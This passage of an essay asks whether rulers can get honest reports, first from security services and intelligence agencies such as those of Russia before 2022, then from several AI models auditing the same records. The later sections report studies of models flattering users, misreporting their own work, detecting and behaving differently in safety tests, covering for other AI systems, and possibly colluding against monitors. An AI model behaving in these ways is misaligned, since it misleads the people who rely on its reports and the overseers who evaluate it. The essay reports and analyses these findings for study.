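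A ruler can't judge his services by how much they cost, either, because a more corrupt service may get a bigger budget and protect him less. Dragu and Gieczewski (2024), in *Strength in Numbers?*, model a security service that spends part of its budget on protecting the ruler and keeps the rest. If he falls, the service loses the money it kept, except for any held safely abroad. Suppose the ruler has 100 to spend, and each unit spent on protection adds one percentage point to his chance of survival. If the service would lose everything with him, he does best to give it 50, of which it spends 25 on protection. If 40 per cent of the money it keeps is safe, he does best to give it 83, of which it spends only 8 on protection.

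One example is the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, which by the 1980s was the largest in the world relative to population. In October 1989 its minister ordered mass arrests to stop the protests against the regime, but his local offices ignored the order.

### Russia before the invasion of Ukraine

Their other example is Russia, whose army performed far worse in Ukraine in 2022 than its budget had led most experts to expect. Three Russian services collected intelligence on Ukraine before President Vladimir Putin invaded. The Federal Security Service (FSB), which mainly works inside Russia, was also responsible for former Soviet states. The Foreign Intelligence Service and military intelligence ran their own agents there. In *Putin's Hydra* (2016), Mark Galeotti described these agencies as bitter rivals for Putin's favour, which they often sought by telling him what he wanted to hear.

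The Russian agencies' reports to Putin remain secret, so the evidence is much thinner than for Iraq. The fullest account, Greg Miller and Catherine Belton's *Russia's spies misread Ukraine and misled Kremlin as war loomed* (Washington Post, August 2022), relies on intercepted messages and on Ukrainian and Western officials, who had their own reasons to make the FSB look foolish. It reports that the FSB's Ukraine unit grew from about 30 officers in 2019 to as many as 160, and that the unit assured Moscow the government in Kyiv would quickly collapse. It also says that in the last days before the invasion, the unit's officers were arranging flats in Kyiv where they expected to live after Russia captured the city.

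On 21 February 2022, three days before the invasion, Putin had his Security Council discuss on television whether to recognise two breakaway regions of Ukraine as independent. Sergei Naryshkin, the head of the Foreign Intelligence Service, suggested giving the West one last chance to press Kyiv into a settlement. Putin told him to speak plainly. Naryshkin stammered and then said he supported making the regions part of Russia, which Putin had not proposed, so Putin corrected him again. Every other official in the room could see how Putin treated a man who departed slightly from the expected answer, but the exchange doesn't show what Naryshkin's service had written in private. Even less is public about what military intelligence told Putin.

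In *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, Egorov and Sonin (2023) explain the invasion by extending their earlier argument that insecure dictators prefer loyal advisers to able ones. A ruler who represses his opponents faces fewer challenges, but he has more to lose if one succeeds, because the winners are likely to treat him as he treated them. He therefore fears betrayal more and picks advisers too poorly informed to know when they would gain by betraying him, which leads him to make worse decisions.

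Suppose a ruler is in real danger one year in five and can protect himself with a costly precaution. An able adviser always recognises the danger and raises a false alarm in 10 per cent of safe years, while a dull one raises a false alarm in 80 per cent. When the able adviser sees a threat, there is a 10 per cent chance that he will side with the opposition and tell the ruler there is no danger. The dull adviser can't tell real threats from imaginary ones, so when he sees a threat, there is only a 1 per cent chance that he will risk betraying the ruler.

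With the able adviser, the ruler loses power in 2 per cent of years and takes precautions in 25 per cent. With the dull one, he loses power in only 0.2 per cent of years but takes precautions in 83 per cent. He should choose the dull adviser if losing power would be more than about 32 times as bad for him as taking a precaution. A ruler who could retire peacefully might consider it 20 times as bad. One who has jailed and killed his opponents might consider it 60 times as bad, which would give him good reason to choose the dull adviser, who sees threats almost everywhere.

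The theory fits Putin's growing repression and his small circle of long-serving advisers. It also explains how a ruler who is neither stupid nor mad can make bad decisions. But Egorov and Sonin offer no evidence of what Putin's advisers knew. Their model also has only one adviser or council, so it doesn't explain why three competing services failed to correct one another.

Miller and Belton's account suggests that at least one of those services had better information than its assurances implied. In April 2021, a polling firm with links to the FSB found that 84 per cent of Ukrainians would regard a further Russian advance as an occupation, and only 2 per cent as a liberation. Early in 2022, 48 per cent said they were ready to defend their country. It isn't clear whether Putin saw these figures. But even a mediocre adviser could have understood them, so fear of contradicting Putin probably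 explains more of the failure than incompetence does.

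## Whether AI systems from different developers err independently

A ruler who doubts his agencies could give the same ledgers, harvest returns and inspection reports to several language models, each from a different developer, and compare their answers without letting any model see another's. The models could read far more of the paperwork than even Stalin did, and they have no family ties to the governor being checked. But because they all work from the same records, their agreement can't expose a forged ledger. It is evidence only of what the ledger implies, and weak evidence if the models tend to misread ledgers in the same way.

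Researchers have measured how often models are wrong on the same forecasts, law questions, mathematics problems and comparisons of written answers. None of these studies tested reports on officials, so their figures are only a rough guide to what a ruler should expect.

### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the widest comparison, covering more than 350 models. It used two public leaderboards and a résumé-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. If two models each picked a wrong answer at random on a four-option question, they would match a third of the time. Models from the same developer or with a similar design had more errors in common, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even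 when their developers and designs differed.

Law is closer to a ruler's business. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) put 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models. The models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but a majority vote of all 15 was right on only 84.3 per cent. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 90.5 per cent, so a ruler who knew in advance which model was best would have done better to use it alone. Some of the shared failures were due to missing information. Two of the hardest questions depended on a government resolution that the researchers hadn't included, and another depended on a court ruling too recent for the models to know.

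Models' errors are even more strongly correlated in forecasting. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, all since overtaken by newer models, to give probabilities for 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. He subtracted the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't) from each forecast and correlated the resulting errors. The average correlation across the three pairs of models was 0.77, and it hardly changed when he removed questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. He cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. By the formula for the effective number of reports, three reports are worth about 1.2 independent ones at a correlation of 0.77, and about 2.1 at 0.2.

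Part of the 0.77 comes from how Spiro measured error, though. Suppose two forecasters who know nothing say 40 or 60 per cent at random about events that happen half the time. They share no method or information, but their errors correlate at 0.96 because the same outcomes surprise them both. The 0.77 therefore doesn't prove that the models reason alike, and the human figures come from other research that may not be comparable. Whether or not the models reason alike, an outcome that surprises all three makes their average wrong too, so a ruler can't fix such errors by averaging the forecasts. All three also overestimated the chance that events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, so their combined forecast was too high.

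Kohli, whose nine models were worth about two independent votes, gave them a task more like checking a minister's summary against the original report. The models read pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.02 per cent if their errors had been independent. An answer counted as right if most of 100 people had chosen it, so some of these errors were on pairs that people also disagree about. But even on pairs where at least 80 per cent of the people agreed, the nine models were worth fewer than three votes. Kohli estimates that ten people would be worth between four and six.

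More recent models do not err more independently. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had AI judges choose the better of two answers in 400 pairs. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different developers, were each right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56. When the researchers added three Gemini models, errors correlated about as strongly between leading models from different developers (0.42 on average) as among the Gemini models (0.40).

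| Reporters | Task | Average error correlation | Worth of three reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three older models (Spiro) | Forecasting events | 0.77 | 1.2 |
| GPT, Claude and Grok (Hossain and colleagues) | Choosing the better answer | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Nine models (Kohli) | Comparing sentences | 0.39 | 1.7 |
| Five small open models (Hossain and colleagues) | Choosing the better answer | 0.20 | 2.1 |
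| Human forecasters (cited by Spiro) | Forecasting | 0.1 to 0.3 | 1.9 to 2.5 |

Correlations between pairs of models also may not show how often all the models fail at once. Suppose there are four equally common kinds of ledger, and each of three models misreads two of them. In one arrangement, models A and B misread the first kind, A and C the second, B and C the third, and nobody misreads the fourth. In another, all three misread the first kind, and each also misreads a different one of the other three. Every pair has an error correlation of 0 in both arrangements, but all three models fail together on a quarter of the ledgers in the second arrangement and never in the first.

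Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how often 67 models from 21 developers all failed on the same question. All 67 got the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems wrong, or 5.2 per cent, while the correlations between pairs of models predicted about 2.3 per cent. The size of that gap is uncertain because 17 problems are few, but no vote among the models can correct an answer that they all get wrong. On programming, all the models Chen tested failed on the same 7.9 per cent of tasks. When Chen removed the options from graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, no model correctly answered 12.7 per cent of them, a much higher share than when the options were given. With four options, some model is likely to pick the right answer by luck. The version without options is closer to a ruler's situation, since he has no list of possible answers to offer when he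 asks where the grain went.

### Why separately built models go wrong together

A ruler who buys AI systems from several developers removes fewer common causes of error than he might expect. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) lists what two systems can share, including their training text, an ancestor model, the training procedure and the tools around them. According to Ghanem, changing the developer removes the shared training procedure and part of the shared ancestry, but usually leaves the training text the same.

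Most developers train their models on much the same public internet, with the same mistakes and gaps. Spiro found a hint that models pick up people's biases this way. Before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, human forecasters' biases across five subject areas correlated at 0.87 with those of the models, but five areas are too few to establish much. If the link is real, the models will tend to overlook the same things as the ruler's own officials.

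Models can also pick up mistakes through distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on an existing model's answers. Two models distilled from the same model are like two agencies that recruit from the same academy. A ruler often won't be able to tell which models have a common source, because outsiders don't know exactly what the leading commercial models were trained on.

The later stages of training may also make models more alike. Developers commonly adjust a finished model towards answers that people or other models prefer, and Spiro suggests this could give different companies' models the same habits. Hossain and colleagues tried one version of this training on three small models, and the average error correlation fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15. So that method alone probably doesn't explain why the leading models share so many errors.

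How similar two models' errors are seems to depend more on their ability than on who developed them. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. In the Colombian law test, Claude Opus's answers were closer to those of Google's Gemini than to those of Claude Sonnet, also made by Anthropic. A natural explanation, suggested by Eckhardt and Lee's theory, is that better models no longer make careless errors and fail only on hard cases, but attempts to confirm this have mostly failed. Kohli found that difficulty accounted for only about 7 per cent of the accuracy his panel lost through shared errors. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty on their main set of questions, the correlation between leading models barely changed. However, these measures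 may miss what makes a case hard for a strong model, because Kohli judged difficulty by how much people disagreed, and Hossain and colleagues by how well weaker models did.

Mistakes in the answer key could also make the models' errors look correlated. If two models each err independently on 5 per cent of yes-or-no questions, and the answer key is wrong on 3 per cent, each model will appear to be about 92 per cent accurate, much like the leading judges. Their apparent errors will correlate at 0.33, because both get marked down for the same correct answers. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping up to a tenth of the labels hardly changed their estimate, but they report this for the weaker models, which err so often that a few bad labels matter little. The leading models may therefore be somewhat more independent than 0.56 suggests.

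### Propaganda in the training text

An autocrat may also contaminate the models himself through his control of the press. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, traced this in China. They collected about 530,000 newspaper articles based on government scripts and another 199,000 from an app that teaches official doctrine. They then searched the Chinese part of a large public collection of training text for documents that repeated long passages from these articles. They found 3.1 million, or 1.64 per cent of the total, about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned certain political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24 per cent. Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who excluded those sites would still let most of this material through.

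Commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic had memorised some phrases typical of state media. When Waight and colleagues supplied the first ten words of such phrases, the models completed between 3 and nearly 10 per cent of them. To test the effect of this kind of text, the researchers further trained Llama 2, Meta's freely downloadable model, on scripted articles from state-controlled media. After 6,400 articles, its answers in Chinese about China's politics were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80 per cent of the time. Unscripted state-media news about the same events had a weaker effect.

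The researchers also asked GPT-3.5 the same questions about China in Chinese and in English, and human raters found the answer to the Chinese question more favourable in 75 per cent of pairs. They then compared answers in English and the local language for 37 countries with a language spoken mainly there. The local-language answers were more favourable, relative to the English ones, in countries where the press was less free. This last result is only a correlation, and people in those countries may write more kindly about their governments for other reasons. The researchers repeated the main tests on newer models and got similar results.

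If a ruler has silenced his newspapers and asks three foreign models in his own language whether his people are content, all three may therefore repeat his propaganda, although no developer set out to please him. The effect is probably smaller when a model works from a ledger it has been given than when it answers from its training, but Waight and colleagues didn't test that. The ruler could easily ask in English too, and if the answers in his own language are consistently more favorable to him, he has reason to distrust them.

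### Two studies that found more variety

At least one comparison found some of the leading models less alike. In *Response drift across frontier large language models*, Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues (2026) had 47 people rate how far ten models' answers to 62 questions departed from an expert's reference answers. Eight of the models departed on much the same questions, with an average correlation of 0.90, but the correlation between Claude and Gemini was only 0.12. Gemini did best on reasoning and badly on specialised professional knowledge, where Claude was far ahead of all the others. If that held generally, the two would make a very good pair, like the agencies that each find a different kind of plot hard.

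The observed correlation of 0.12 probably doesn't hold generally. In Kohli's study, which used different tasks and may have used different versions, a Claude model and a Gemini model had the most correlated errors of all 36 pairs, at 0.60. The 0.12 figure comes from only 62 questions, so the true correlation could be about 0.35. The ratings also measure distance from one particular answer, and a good answer can differ from it. The other eight models, including ChatGPT, received average ratings below 2 out of 5, and it is hard to believe they were wrong as often as that suggests.

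*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study to what the ruler has in mind, because several AI analysts worked from the same records. The analysts were two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which write and run their own analyses. Each analyzed the same survey data 20 times, without memory of earlier runs, to find out whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. In an earlier project, 73 human teams had done the same task and reached widely differing estimates. Codex's methods varied about as much as the human teams' did, and Claude Code tried about three times as many versions of the analysis as Codex. Most of the agents' estimates were close to those of the human teams.

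This is good evidence that AI analysts don't all use the same method. It is weaker evidence that their errors are independent, because nobody knows the true answer to the question about immigration. The two agents also departed from the human teams in the same direction when they combined several survey questions into a single measure. When the researchers told the agents to look for results that supported the hypothesis, the share of runs in which Claude Code declared it supported rose from 10 to 90 per cent, while its estimates stayed almost the same. If a ruler sends the same leading question to every model, their agreement may therefore come from his wording.

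### Making the errors less alike

Rewording the request or telling models to reason differently does little to make their errors more independent. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) reports that giving copies of one model different strategies in a mathematics competition, such as trying small cases or working backwards, didn't help. Kohli's models were still worth about two independent votes when he rephrased the question, and when he had them reason step by step, their average error correlation rose from 0.39 to 0.46.

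Choosing models from different families, which usually means different developers, helps a little. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) tested 15 open models, which anyone can download, on true and false claims, using simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairs from different families had an error correlation of 0.26, compared with 0.36 for pairs from the same family. But both models in a different-family pair accepted the same false claim 8.9 per cent of the time, compared with 9.8 per cent for same-family pairs. With another type of classifier, different-family pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs.

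The accuracy of the models matters as much as the correlation between their errors. If two models each accept 20 per cent of false claims, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share that both accept from 9.8 to 8.2 per cent. Lowering each model's error rate from 20 to 17 per cent, while the correlation stays at 0.36, reduces it to 8.0 per cent.

Combining models of different ability looks more promising. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, the errors of leading models and small open models correlated at only 0.07. Adding five open models to six leading ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the open models were wrong on about a third of the pairs, which must have included many that a strong model got right.

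Suppose a ruler's main model is wrong in 8 per cent of cases. A second, equally accurate model whose errors have a correlation of 0.56 with the main model's will disagree with it in about 6 or 7 cases out of a hundred, and the main model will be wrong in about 3 of those. An open model that is wrong 34 per cent of the time, with an error correlation of 0.07, will expose 4 or 5 of the main model's mistakes, but it will disagree in 35 cases. The ruler must investigate more than five times as many disagreements to find one extra mistake. Adding weaker models may not improve a simple vote either. On the 400 pairs, the mixed panel of eleven was right 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 93.3 per cent for the trio of GPT, Claude and Grok. On a separate set of questions about safety, where the leading models were less accurate, the mixed panel did better, with 71.3 per cent against 68.

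Similarity between models also matters when one checks another's report. Goel and colleagues found that AI judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for accuracy. One large Qwen model, made by Alibaba, marked 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67 per cent of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was clearly more accurate.

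Giving AI systems a second set of records to check against probably reduces shared errors more than adding a system from a second developer. In *JuryProbe*, Zhou and Lin (2026) gave three small models factual claims with an altered number or name. With nothing to check the claims against, all three accepted the same altered number about three times as often as they would have if their errors were independent, and the same altered name 18 times as often. When the researchers supplied a trusted reference text with each claim, the three models never all accepted the same false claim. This was a best case, since the references were accurate by design. When a search program fetched the references instead, the models still accepted fewer false claims than they had without references, but they also rejected more true ones. A ruler could apply the same method by giving the models the railway's freight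 records along with the governor's ledger, much as Kurman compared the census with the registers.

Giving the systems different tasks can also reduce shared errors. A ruler might have one model look for missing grain, another look for officials who spend more than they are paid, and an ordinary program add up the columns. Ghanem argues that rule-based tools don't have the blind spots that language models share, at least for the kinds of error the rules cover. The program won't detect a bribe, but a misleading note beside a sum won't change its total.

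The ruler also needs a way to tell how independent his models are. Gorbett and colleagues offer a check that works even when nobody knows the truth. The ruler asks each model about a claim and, separately, about its opposite. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, and two models that each accept both have made the same mistake. In the worst case they found, 37 per cent of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and the check could show that at least 11 per cent were. It can't catch models that consistently accept a false claim and reject its true opposite.

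The ruler would learn more from planted errors. Known plots are too rare to show how often spies fail together, but he can run a model on as many test cases as he likes. His auditors could plant a fraud in each of 300 honest ledgers. Suppose two models each miss 20 per cent of the frauds. Both should miss the same fraud in about 12 ledgers if their errors are independent, and in about 36 if the correlation is 0.5, which is easy to tell apart. But the auditors can only plant frauds they can think of, and a clever governor may have thought of others.

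## What would make an AI system report the truth to a ruler

Planting frauds in ledgers tests how well a model spots missing grain, but the ruler also needs the model to tell him plainly what it found. A treasurer who wants the governor's job has a strong reason to tell him. A language model has no career to advance, and its conduct depends on how its developer trained it and on its instructions for the task.

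Instructions can replace part of the treasurer's motive. The ruler can tell one model to find everything wrong with the governor's accounts and another to find everything in the governor's favour, which gives the ruler Dewatripont and Tirole's two advocates without any rewards. A model can also defend a man accused of treason without risking prison, which made that role the hardest to fill at a dictator's court. But a model generally looks where somebody has told it to, while the treasurer will keep looking for years on his own initiative.

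Training can teach a model to flatter the ruler. Developers adjust their models towards answers that raters prefer, and a rater who can't check an answer is in the position of Prendergast's supervisor, with the model as his yes man. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that raters' preferences reward flattery. It also cites a comparison of 17 models in which training on such preferences increased flattery, while greater size and training in reasoning made models more resistant. Early tests, by contrast, found that larger models more often repeated the answer the user preferred, according to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026).

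### No ambition, no family and many copies

A model that only reads ledgers and writes reports can't become governor or command troops, so the ruler can use the ablest one available, whereas Egorov and Sonin expect an insecure dictator to avoid able men. But a system with no ambition to rule may still misreport its own work. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick and tentative test of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 that at first found almost no cheating on most tasks. A closer look showed that in some cases the model had claimed its solutions used different numbers from the ones in its code, much like a factory director who counted May's guns in April.

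A governor who steals grain can't silence an AI model by jailing its relatives or offering it a share. But he can still bribe the clerks who supply its ledgers. And if the ruler has the model retrained whenever it displeases him, its reports will end up matching what he wants to hear, even if he never frightens anyone.

Extra copies of a model cost little to run, but ten copies give the ruler hardly more information than one, because they make mostly the same mistakes. They are more useful as the experimental control that Landau thought governments lacked. The ruler can give two copies the same ledger, change one thing in one copy's instructions, and see whether their reports differ. He can't do this with a minister, because the minister would remember the first conversation.

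### Flattery

AI models shift their answers towards what the user seems to want, though not out of fear, as a subordinate might. Myra Cheng, Dan Jurafsky and four colleagues at Stanford published the best-known measurement of this in *Science* in March 2026. They gave 11 models real requests for personal advice and compared the replies with people's. Lee (2026), in *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* (What Is AI Flattery?), reports that people approved of the asker's conduct 39 per cent of the time and the models 49 percentage points more often. Some English-language reports say 49 per cent more often, which would put the models' approval rate at only about 58 per cent. Lee's reading fits better, since the most flattering model approved 94 per cent of the time, 55 points above people. The researchers also used about 2,000 stories from an internet forum where most commenters had blamed the writer, and the models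 took the writer's side in 51 per cent of them.

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages* summarises another experiment, in which models affirmed whichever side of a moral conflict the user took in 48 per cent of cases. If Ickes and Hopkins had each described their quarrel to such a model, it might have told each man he was right.

These studies concern private quarrels, where there is often no record to check. The effect looks milder on matters of opinion. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compared seven models' independent conclusions with their answers to the user. Models that disagreed with the user's opinion often moved to partial agreement, but rarely or never to full agreement. A ruler who is wrong about the harvest is then more likely to get a vague answer than a false one, though he may well take the vague answer as support.

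Buying from several developers doesn't avoid the problem. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) tested 102 models from 17 companies, and every one gave more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Newer models were neither better nor worse on average. But Vladimir Gubailovsky reports in TechInsider on a different Stanford study, in which agreeing with the user was one of three weaknesses that had grown over time, so it is unclear whether the problem is getting worse.

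A ruler's rank may influence an AI system less than it influences human subordinates. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages* cites work in which models reliably flattered users who simply stated an opinion, while a claim to expertise made almost no difference. A junior clerk who includes the ruler's opinion in a question could therefore distort the answer as much as the ruler himself would.

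The obvious remedy is again for the ruler to keep his opinion to himself. He can also use copies of a model to measure how far it moves towards his opinion, whereas in the harvest example he had to guess how far the watchers moved. Suppose he tells one copy that he expects 120 and another that he expects 60, and they report 110 and 65. The reports differ by 45 and his stated expectations by 60, so the model moves three-quarters of the way from its own count to the figure he states, and its own count must be 80. The calculation fails if the model moves further towards good news than towards bad, or if it just repeats the figure it is given.

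Telling a model not to flatter works less well than having it consider what the answer would be under the opposite assumption. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) found in *SWAY* that the instruction reduced flattery moderately in six models and could backfire. Considering the opposite assumption reduced flattery almost to zero, and the models still responded to real evidence.

The ruler has to want the remedy. Lee describes an experiment with 2,405 people in which those who talked to a flattering model became surer they were right and less willing to apologise, yet trusted that model more and were keener to use it again. A ruler who picks his models by how much he enjoys their reports will make the same mistake as Goebbels, who preferred his admirers' letters to the SD's surveys.

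### Refusal

A model may also decline the work. In March 2026, the Stanford political scientist Andrew Hall tested five models on 138 authoritarian scenarios in *The Dictatorship Eval*, including requests to build a mass surveillance system, spread disinformation and find a company's critics in its user data. The scenarios had six levels of difficulty, from blunt requests to ordinary programming jobs whose purpose was clear only from the surrounding code. Other models graded each answer out of 5, and a score of 4 or more counted as resistance.

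Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request, and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most. Grok 4 complied with half of them and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80 per cent. All five complied with almost all of the programming jobs. So a model's refusal of a direct request doesn't reliably predict what it will help with as a small part of a larger system.

By July the test covered 20 models, with 103 new scenarios at nine levels. Live in the Future's *The Alignment Tax*, a blog post, reproduces the leaderboard, which included these scores:

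| Model | Developer | Requests resisted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 91.3% |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 90.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 85.4% |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | 66.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 53.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 11.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | DeepSeek | 1.0% |

The post gives Meta's Llama 4 Maverick 0 per cent overall but 100 per cent on direct requests, which is impossible if the direct requests count towards the total. It also argues that the most resistant models are too cautious to be useful, but a test made up of authoritarian requests can't show how often a model refuses harmless ones.

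An AI system would probably seldom refuse to check a governor's grain for a ruler, since this is ordinary auditing. It would refuse more often if he asked for a list of disloyal officials, though much would depend on how many people stood to lose. In *PowerBench*, Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026) sent 24 models requests for help in taking power from somebody else. With step-by-step reasoning switched off, the models refused 41.3 per cent of requests when a whole society would lose power, but only 13.8 per cent when one person would. A minister who wanted help to push out a single rival would therefore usually get it.

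If an AI system openly refuses to answer, the ruler knows that he has no report, so the refusal does less harm to his information than a spy's silence. An evasive answer is worse than an open refusal. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* that Chinese-developed models were more likely to refuse the same political request when it concerned China than when it concerned a foreign or invented country. The models refused some requests involving plain criticism of the government as well as requests to organise people, and in Chinese they refused less and changed the subject more. A government that relied on such models to learn what its citizens complain about might hear less than it wanted to.

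A ruler whose AI model keeps refusing him can switch to a more compliant one, much as an insecure dictator picks a less able deputy. He may not have to give up much ability, since DeepSeek V4 Pro is a capable model and resisted only 12 of the 103 requests. For the officials, a refusal may be all that keeps them off the list. Hall gives a case for letting models refuse, which is that systems doing so much of the work ought to have decent values, and a case against, which is that private companies would then decide what an elected government may ask for. The case against is much weaker where nobody elected the government.

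### Leniency between AI systems

The governor's office may well use a language model to write its reports, so the ruler's model will often be judging another model's work. The Decoder's *Language models tend to favor other LLMs* likens the favouritism towards similar models that Goel and colleagues found in AI judges to recruiters' preference for candidates like themselves. The cause is probably that a judge fails to detect mistakes it would have made itself, rather than any loyalty. The effect is much the same for the ruler, who therefore has reason to have the governor's report checked by a model unlike the one that wrote it.

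There is also evidence against a general sympathy between AI systems. When Martorell and colleagues rewrote their requests so that the user claimed to be an AI agent, the odds of refusal roughly doubled for requests to take power from somebody. However, a system that refuses to help another might still not report it.

It is harder to test whether models keep quiet about one another's failures. *Coercion and deception in AI to AI management* describes one test, in which a model manages another AI system, called Atlas, that politely declines its task every time. The manager can press Atlas harder, report that the task has failed, or falsely report that Atlas has completed it. The instructions don't ask for pressure or a lie, so either would be the manager's own choice. The manager is in much the same position as the party secretary who kept quiet about the tank factory in Chelyabinsk. A ruler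 could run the same test before he let one system supervise others.

### Would the watchers collude?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect something worse than leniency from more capable systems. In *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they imagine a few children who govern a city of sociopaths split into warring factions. The children use a treasure chest to reward anyone who informs on a plot, which works until the sociopaths are able to take the chest.

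Suppose ten systems could share a prize of 1,000 if they all kept quiet and their plot succeeded, and the ruler pays 40 to one that informs. Each share is 100, so a system gains more by informing if the plot has less than a 40 per cent chance of success. With a hundred systems, each share is only 10, and informing is always better. More watchers make collusion harder here, as with the inspectors. But Yudkowsky and Soares think the prize would be control of the universe's resources. If that prize is worth a million, a hundred systems would each get 10,000, and informing is better only if the plot's chance of success is below 0.4 per cent.

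They add that a monitoring system must be clever enough to detect the other systems' deception, but not so clever that it might betray its owners. They also point out that separately trained models can already pass each other messages that people don't notice.

Researchers who favour competition reply that the people who set up the systems also set the terms on which they compete. In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training two systems to argue against each other before a human judge. One wins exactly what the other loses, so no bargain over the judge's reward can leave both better off. Irving and his colleagues hoped lying would be harder than exposing a lie. Suppose two systems give different totals for a ledger of 10,000 entries. The judge asks each system to total the two halves separately, and they must disagree about at least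 one half. If he keeps halving the part in dispute, he reaches a single entry within 14 steps and can read it himself.

Akbir Khan and colleagues tested a simple form of debate in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Two models argued for different answers to a question about a story that the judges couldn't read. Human judges chose the right answer 88 per cent of the time after a debate, compared with 60 per cent without one.

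In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler argued that people can also prevent collusion by making the systems differ in training, aims and information, and by giving them no lasting memory or private channel. Memory matters because the inspectors the governor bribed every year kept quiet only because they hoped for more bribes. A copy that the ruler uses once and then shuts down can't collect later bribes, so it would do better to take the reward for reporting. This assumes that the copy doesn't care what other copies receive later.

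The two sides disagree mainly about whether the systems could gain something from outside the game. The systems in Khan's experiment could not, so the result doesn't refute Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, which is about systems able to seize power. The case for debate looks stronger for models that check grain ledgers today. Two such models are more likely to fail by accepting the same false total, which leaves no dispute to judge. Debate also needs a judge who is willing to change his mind, and Stalin didn't change his after reading 87 warnings.

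### When the watcher suspects a test

An old way to check an inspector is to have somebody offer him a fake bribe. He can't tell it from a real one, so his behaviour in the test is a fair sample of his behaviour elsewhere. This kind of check is harder to use on recent AI models, which often suspect they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, warned in December 2026 in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. Its technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected. In one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96 per cent of runs, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

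Planting frauds to test a model can mislead a ruler if the model can tell them from real ones. Suppose it reports 95 per cent of frauds when it suspects a test and 60 per cent when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96 per cent of planted frauds but only 10 per cent of real ones, it will report about 94 per cent of the planted frauds and about 64 per cent of the real ones. If it were just as suspicious of real frauds, it would report about 94 per cent of those too, and the test would be accurate.

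The evidence on how much models change their behaviour when they know they are being tested is mixed. When peralice told Fable 5.2 that a task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, its rate of cheating fell from 34 to 7 per cent, but the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57 to 53. OpenAI's Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that simply telling a model about the evaluation made no significant difference. The model's beliefs about the test's purpose did matter, and telling it the right purpose or a wrong one moved its results substantially in opposite directions. All six models they studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable real work, so a test can also make a model look less reliable than it is.

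In its published guidance, Anthropic asks Claude to behave the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that in 43 per cent of the company's audits of Mythos 5.2, a reviewer linked the model's awareness of a test to something it chose to do. The company gave little indication of whether this made the model's behaviour better or worse. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports similar findings for the Chinese models Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

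A model may suspect a test without mentioning it, so counting mentions doesn't show how often it suspects one. Apollo Research, which tests models for developers, found that GPT-5.6 Sol said it suspected a test in 16 per cent of samples, compared with 43 per cent for a version of GPT-5.5. Forkast quotes Apollo's warning that the newer model might be less aware of tests, or its awareness might only be harder to see.

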